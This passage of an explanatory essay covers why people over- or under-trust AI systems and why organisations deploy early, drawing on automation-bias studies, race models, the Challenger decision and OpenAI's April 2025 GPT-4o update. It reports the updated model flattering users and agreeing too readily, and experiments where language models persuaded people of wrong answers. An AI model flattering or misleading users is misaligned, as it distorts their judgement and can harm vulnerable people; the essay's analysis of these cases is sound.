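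Leveson proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The hospital could pay someone outside the project to search for patients whom the program would wrongly leave waiting. It could also decide before the busy-shift trial which result would show that the program is not safe enough. If the program alone misses 6 emergencies per thousand, nurses have to catch at least two thirds of those to stay within the board's limit. If they catch fewer, the program stays off during busy shifts.

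## Why do people trust an AI system too much or too little?

Few people who rely on an AI system read its safety case. They judge it by their own experience with it, how its answers sound, and the failures they remember, and any of these can mislead them.

Ordinary use gives people too small a sample to judge rare failures, so the same program can leave some of them too confident and others too doubtful. Suppose a nurse has used the triage program for 100 waiting patients. If the program misses one emergency per thousand patients, there is a 90% chance that it missed none among hers. If the vendor's update has raised the rate to a dangerous four per thousand, that chance is still 67%. With the safe version, about one nurse in ten would have at least one missed emergency in her first hundred patients, and the program would look to her at least ten times worse than it is.

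A run of successes also makes people look less carefully. In a 2005 simulation by Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, far fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked without it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributes such lapses to how people divide their attention. A nurse with forty people in the queue has good reason to give less attention to a program that is nearly always right. As a result, people check better machines less. Lyell and Coiera reported in 2016 that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

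### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including what people can see for themselves. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, mainly for aircraft cockpits. In a simulator experiment they published with colleagues in 1998, every pilot who received a false engine-fire alert shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine because of an alert alone, and would only reduce its power to idle.

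*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on trusting a machine too much. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then simulated a fire by filling the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed its direction instead of leaving by the marked exit they had come in through.

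All thirteen volunteers followed a robot they had just seen perform badly, but a sample that small is compatible with up to a fifth of people refusing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations: the volunteers may have sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In further trials, with 42 volunteers in all, people began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

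Automation bias is much weaker in some other settings. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education a few seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Respondents then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

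Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets better judges of when to rely on AI, but acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task itself, so they had less reason to accept the AI's wrong answers. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

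The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

### Giving up on a machine that is better

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

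*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this kind of rejection and tested one cause of it. In the first study, 361 people forecast how well real business students had done on their course. Some of them first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or did neither. Each person then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it.

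Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, they were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. People's own errors were larger but did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves.

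These participants saw a run of ordinary inaccuracies, so the studies do not measure how much one dramatic failure reduces trust after a long good record. Dietvorst and colleagues think it would reduce trust a lot, and give the example of a driver who stops trusting a satnav after one bad detour but would forgive the same mistake in themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes something similar in industrial automation, where trust drops after a first failure and recovers slowly.

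Later researchers often cited *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that most of that paper's participants who had not seen the model perform chose it. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. People moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would go up to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the other label.

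Even the people who preferred the algorithm trusted it too little. Someone who hears one random stranger's guess should usually move their own about halfway towards it. The algorithm's estimate was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved more weight than a single stranger's. Professional forecasters in national security gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The two teams' findings are consistent if people start out fairly willing to use an algorithm but lose too much trust in it once they see it err.

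### What held up with language models

Unlike these older aids, chatbots argue for their answers in fluent prose. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that bilingual speakers relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the chance that a confidently worded answer was wrong and that a person would rely on it anyway was between 7% and 12%.

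In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments and secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant was right. Compared with working without AI, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Participants accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Using the assistant also raised their confidence, even after errors.

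People therefore still show automation bias with language models, but they can still be better off using them. If the effects stay the same whatever the assistant's overall accuracy, having it helps on average when it gets more than 37.5% of answers right (25p > 15(1 − p), where p is the share it gets right). In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis, even though it misled a few of them. Over-reliance is most damaging where a wrong answer harms far more than a right one helps, as in an emergency department.

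*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that provide the most detailed evidence on how people learn to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The third experiment had 420 students and used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, and on the last question it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of.

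| In the first four conversations, the model was | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% accepted its wrong final answer | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned whether to trust the model within four short conversations. Without feedback, they learned nothing useful, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Other students received only a one-line hint naming the same wrong answer. 17% of them accepted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so much of the model's influence came from the way it argued. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Jones and colleagues had instructed the model to persuade and picked questions that people find hard.

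The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. In the last, GPT-5 persuaded 90% if all its earlier advice had been right, but 55% if half of it had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

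It is hard to explain this result by algorithm aversion, a special intolerance of machine error, even though errors hurt the machine's standing much more than the humans'. Jones and colleagues did not say who the adviser was, and about half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. GPT-5 with a mixed record was also still at least as persuasive as a human. Dietvorst's finding that people start out trusting a machine and lose confidence when they see it err has held up, at least when someone shows them the errors, but these experiments do not show people abandoning a machine for a human who performs worse.

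### Why a trust score can mislead

People often use an AI system differently from how they rate it. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then accepted its final answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the always-right model. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made similar donation decisions whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

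One reason people trust an AI system too much or too little is that they have to judge one answer at a time, and their opinion of the system as a whole, which questionnaires measure, may not help them do that. A student may suspect that a chatbot is often wrong but not know whether it is wrong about a particular question. Checking also takes effort, and someone who can't do the task alone may have nothing better to rely on than the system's answer.

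Counting how often people agree with an AI system doesn't show how much they rely on it, because they may have reached the same answer by themselves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and describe two measures that avoid this problem by using only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Even these measures are difficult to use with language models, because an answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes.

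An invented example shows why both measures are needed. The triage program and a nurse disagree about 200 patients over some months. The program is right about 120 of them and the nurse about 80. The vendor then tries three changes to the screen.

| Screen | Nurse follows the program when it is right (of 120) | Nurse follows it when it is wrong (of 80) | Share of all advice followed | Correct decisions (of 200) |
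|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90 | 20 | 55% | 150 |
| Label with a fluent explanation | 108 | 56 | 82% | 132 |
| Label with a general warning | 60 | 10 | 35% | 130 |
| Label with the vital sign that decided it | 100 | 12 | 56% | 168 |

The fluent explanation makes the nurse trust the program more, which a survey would probably record as a success. But she makes 18 fewer correct decisions, because she accepts 18 more pieces of good advice and 36 more of bad. Her relative AI reliance rises from 75% to 90%, while her relative self-reliance falls from 75% to 30%. The warning makes her trust the program less and does about as much harm. The last screen barely changes how often she follows the program, but it helps her tell good advice from bad, and she makes 18 more correct decisions than with the label alone.

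### Which remedies improve the match

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they often don't help. Raees and Papangelis found that showing people similar past cases, or the features that weighed most in the AI's answer, had no effect on appropriate reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a nurse can check "pulse 140" in seconds, but a paragraph on why the patient's overall pattern is reassuring gives her nothing to check.

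Showing the system's confidence should help if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis list it as having no effect, but they cite only one study.

Warnings mostly lower people's trust in correct and incorrect answers alike. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways to help people rely appropriately on language-model advice, including a disclaimer attached to every answer. All three reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A disclaimer on every answer can't help people tell which answers are right. Jones and colleagues also told their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but most still accepted false answers.

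A more promising remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis count such methods, which force people to think for themselves, among the few that helped. Getting a second opinion also helped. But everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before talking to the chatbot, and it still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. Deciding first may protect people better against a bare recommendation than against a persuasive conversation. Most of this evidence also comes from people with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used novices.

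*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could adjust them, even slightly. This is useful when people trust an algorithm too little even though it forecasts better than they do. But the appeal comes from having some control, which would make a bad algorithm more attractive too.

The evidence for training is weaker. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to training. Haritz and colleagues propose that schools teach calibrated trust by having pupils build and modify simple models. They support this with argument and earlier research but have not tested it.

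Quick feedback is the remedy with the clearest support, but it does not fully solve the problem. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a faulty assistant still made people less accurate even though they received feedback on every puzzle and money for correct answers. The triage nurses seldom get such feedback, but the hospital could send them all a weekly list of the waiting patients who turned out to be emergencies.

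## Why do organisations deploy before the evidence is in?

An organisation can judge a system's risk accurately and still deploy it too early, because it benefits from launching while other people bear much of the harm. It may also misjudge the risk, often because its own staff's warnings don't reach decision-makers or are overruled. Better evidence helps with misjudgement, but it doesn't restrain a firm that already knows the danger and profits by accepting it.

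### What a firm gains by launching now

Suppose a firm can launch a system now or wait until further work has removed its main danger. Launching now is worth B to the firm in extra profit. The system will cause an accident with probability p, the accident would do harm worth H, and the firm would bear a share s of that harm. The firm's expected loss is p × s × H, so it gains by launching when

p < B/(sH).

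If B is $10 million, H is $500 million and s is 10%, an accident would cost the firm $50 million, so it can expect to gain by launching whenever the probability of an accident is below 20%. Counting all the harm would put the limit at 2%. At a probability of 10%, the firm gains $10 million against an expected loss of $5 million, while everyone else has an expected loss of $45 million.

People who never agreed to take part in a test often bear the rest of the harm. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how Britain used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test for visa applicants. Without understanding how often the program was wrong, the government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Courts can raise s by making whoever deploys such a system pay for more of the harm.

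A firm with a low s won't necessarily launch too early, because other people may also share the gain. If launching now were worth another $90 million to customers, beyond what they pay, the limit that counts everyone's gains and losses would be 100/500, or 20%, the same as the firm's own. If customers gained more than that, the firm would sometimes wait when launching would be better overall.

B is the gain from launching now instead of later, so it depends on how long the firm would have to wait. If a three-week test would remove the danger and cost $1 million in lost profit, the same firm would do better to wait whenever p exceeded 2%, even if it didn't care about the public. When a firm skips a quick test of a serious danger, it has probably underestimated p or never thought of the danger.

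### Racing a rival

Competition raises B, because a firm that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push developers racing to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus q finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

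In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level q, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth q(1 − e) to the team on average, with its own, worth q, so the team gains qe. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. No team can gain by changing its safety when the two effects balance, at qe/µ = 1/n. This gives q = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

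The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1. At this value, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
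| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity increase the danger here, as one would expect. Information also increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When precautions slow a team only a little compared with differences in capability (a high µ), the danger falls in every version.

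Every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the disasters do not come from false confidence. However, the model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that a disaster is equally bad for all teams, and that each team sets its precautions once. These assumptions suit a race to a single world-changing system better than the market for hospital software, where the second vendor can still make money. The model is better evidence for the direction of each factor's effect than for its size.

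Its result about information is also awkward to use as advice, because Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The wiki entry *AI race* adds that public talk of a winner-takes-all contest may make rivals less willing to cooperate.

### One optimist among several careful developers

Developers who care only about the common good can still launch too early as a group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several parties can take an action that affects everybody. Each party estimates the value of acting and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic party decides for all of them.

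Suppose launching a certain kind of system would do net harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in a developer's estimate. The estimates are right on average, and their errors are normally distributed. A developer launches only if it estimates a net benefit, which requires an error of more than one standard deviation in the optimistic direction. This happens 16% of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. This is true even if no developer is biased or greedy, because the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

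The 58% depends on the errors being independent. Developers who run the same public tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance would fall back to 16%.

Many independent developers make a bad launch more likely, and the same curse makes a good launch less likely when several parties can each veto it, as the four who had to approve the triage program could. If any one of five bodies can block a launch that is worthwhile by one standard deviation, at least one will do so 58% of the time.

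Bostrom and colleagues recommend that developers pool their evidence or, if they can't, that each demand a more favourable estimate before acting alone. They calculate that, under certain assumptions about how valuable launches tend to be, each of four developers should act only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation. The chance that at least one of them launches the harmful system then falls from 50% to 9%. But if a launch is worthwhile by half a standard deviation, the stricter rule also lowers the chance that someone goes ahead, from 99% to 77%.

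*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The model of the curse gives some support to acting alone, since a group in which anyone may act rarely misses a good opportunity. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is milder if the action can be undone. A company can withdraw a chatbot update within a day or so, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

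### How warnings got lost at NASA

These models treat an organisation as a single decision-maker, but the people who approve a launch rely on what others tell them about the danger. The inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger shows in unusual detail how that can go wrong. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that were meant to seal it.

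In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report, Feynman found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have confused how safe the shuttle had to be with how safe it was.

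The engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated the chance of a failure caused by those engines at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters and engines, estimated it at 1 in 300.

The shuttle's flight record could not have settled the argument. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. If one flight in 100 ended in disaster, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. If the managers were right, the chance was nearly 100%, so 24 successes were only about 1.3 times as likely under their estimate as under the engineers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about one in 68.

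The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that NASA imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, after an O-ring failed on an earlier flight. The constraint formally barred flights until someone had dealt with the problem, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The two most senior officials in the launch reviews did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the readiness papers for Challenger did not mention the O-rings.

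On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, objected to launching in the cold. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, decided not to pass the objection up to the next level. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass it on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

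### Who had to prove what

Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joint too slowly. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On a conference call, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour to confer. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

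Lund testified that in all its earlier dealings with Marshall, Thiokol had had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the joint would fail, and they couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described the same reversal. When NASA officials asked him to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data, and somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. With so little evidence, nobody could have proved the launch either safe or unsafe, so the outcome depended on which side had to supply the proof.

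The pressure to launch did not override every objection. NASA had called off an attempt earlier that day because of high crosswinds. Wind speed is easy to measure and compare with a limit, whereas Boisjoly had only photographs of soot and his own judgement. Deadline pressure may be most likely to override concerns about risks that nobody has yet measured.

### Near misses that looked like successes

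Earlier flights had come back with eroded O-rings, and officials treated their safe return as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a test had shown it would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that if a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

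NASA also relaxed its criteria for the shuttle's main engines as problems appeared. Its original rule for turbine blades required two sample parts to run without failure for twice as long as the approved part would run. After inspectors found cracks at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, with no margin. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, not a crack, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that NASA knew this.

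The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers investigated each unexpected result, found a reason to think it tolerable, and then judged the next one against what they had already accepted. Vaughan rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken the rules and gambled with the astronauts' lives. Boisjoly's testimony fits her account in one respect. He had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly with the flawed joint in ordinary weather, but the cold alarmed him.

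*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, also holds that people there sincerely believed the joints were safe. But it disputes the Commission's claim that poor communication was to blame, and argues that the investigators judged events with hindsight and ignored the many successful tests. The objection about hindsight also applies to Vaughan's idea. Organisations tolerate many oddities that never hurt anyone, but after an accident, any of them can look like a step towards disaster.

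The chapter's own evidence makes that defence less convincing. Two Marshall engineers warned in January 1978 that the joint could leak hot gas and cause a catastrophic failure, and a year later they called the design "completely unacceptable". The company that supplied the O-rings said NASA was asking the rings to do more than they were designed for. Hardy later said the booster tests had been too few and too mild to give realistic information.

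Vaughan's account explains well why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, but it explains the decision on the night before the launch less well. Managers approved a launch with 26°F in the forecast, far outside all previous experience and against the advice of the engineers who knew the joint best. The Commission's emphasis on missing information and a reversed burden of proof explains that decision better.

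### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its own testers had doubts about the new version. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that account "relatively thin". He compared OpenAI's much fuller follow-up of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage.

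OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding some answers more than others. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a release. These mostly concerned deliberate misuse, but they also covered the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk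 for some time.

Expert testers also spent time talking with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was poor evidence that the model was safe, because people often like being flattered. Suppose the team had begun with a 20% suspicion that the update was too sycophantic, and that users would prefer a sycophantic update 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. Learning that users preferred the update should then have raised the suspicion to 27% (0.18/0.66). These numbers are invented, but whenever users like flattery, their approval should make a tester more worried about sycophancy.

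*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a more specific warning. Users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning became vaguer between the testers and OpenAI's published explanation.

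OpenAI released the update on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even minor changes along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most because it allows a tester's impression to stop a release without quantitative evidence, though someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether the impression is serious enough.

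OpenAI could have developed a sycophancy test quickly. Its competitor Anthropic had had one since 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI therefore seems to have had little to gain by launching without one, and it more likely misjudged the risk than knowingly took it.

### What holds firms back

A firm that causes an accident may lose customers and investors as well as paying compensation. If this loss of reputation costs R, the firm gains by launching only when p < B/(sH + R). In the earlier example, an R of $200 million lowers the firm's limit from 20% to 4%, and an R of $450 million lowers it to 2%. Reputation can therefore substitute for much of liability, provided that people notice the harm and know who caused it.

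OpenAI's experience shows that concern for reputation can make a company fix an obvious fault quickly but leave less visible ones in place. Users ridiculed the April update as soon as it came out, and within three days the company decided to withdraw it. But the March version it restored was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not tie these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days. Such harm emerges slowly and in private, so it damages a company's reputation much later than an absurd compliment that users can post online.

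Repeat customers can even reward the less safe product. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and which outside psychiatrists found better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers restrain a firm only if they can recognise what is bad for them, and they often can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

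Staff are better placed to see the danger, but before both the Challenger launch and the GPT-4o release, managers heard their objections and went ahead. These cases can't show how often objections fail, because an objection that stops a launch rarely leads to an inquiry or a newspaper investigation. An earlier objection at OpenAI ended differently. In 2020 some employees argued that it was risky to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, use the company's models. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025 it announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

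Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were objecting again in late 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer thought the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so the article is better evidence of what employees believe than of how dangerous the models are.

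The companies' responses suggest they are willing to accept some delay. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work. Neither statement shows how much profit the company would give up if a rival were about to launch.

Holding back a release also doesn't remove all the risk. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that uses a model only in-house has already deployed it, and few people outside the company can object.

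## What does it cost to hold back a system that is safe?

Holding back a ready system allows harm that it would have prevented, but the people harmed are hard to identify. If the hospital leaves its ready triage program off, nurses miss about 150 emergencies a year instead of 50. Neither the patients the program would have caught nor their families know that it could have helped. If the hospital switches it on, each of the 50 patients still missed has a record showing that the program rated them as able to wait. Their families can blame the program, even though a nurse working alone might have made the same mistake.

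The economist Thomas Schelling described this difference in 1968. He observed that the public will send money to save one little girl who needs an operation but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will cause slightly more deaths across a state.

### How drug regulators learn to wait

In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had blocked its sale in the United States because of inadequate testing, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed the time limit on the FDA's reviews.

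In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what these rules cost patients. Companies introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year as drugs before 1962 and 16 a year afterwards. Using data from before the change, Peltzman estimated that the number would have stayed at about 41 without it.

The loss would not matter if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been buying many useless new drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs would have dropped as doctors learned from experience. But new drugs held about 8% of their markets both one year and four years after introduction. He concluded that the rules prevented little waste and cost consumers a net $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions. These figures leave out any gain in safety, and he warned against taking them too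 literally.

The fall in new drugs is better established than Peltzman's view of their value, which assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator to judge trials, cheap, poor trials drive out good ones. The FDA also told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's choice of important drugs was highly subjective.

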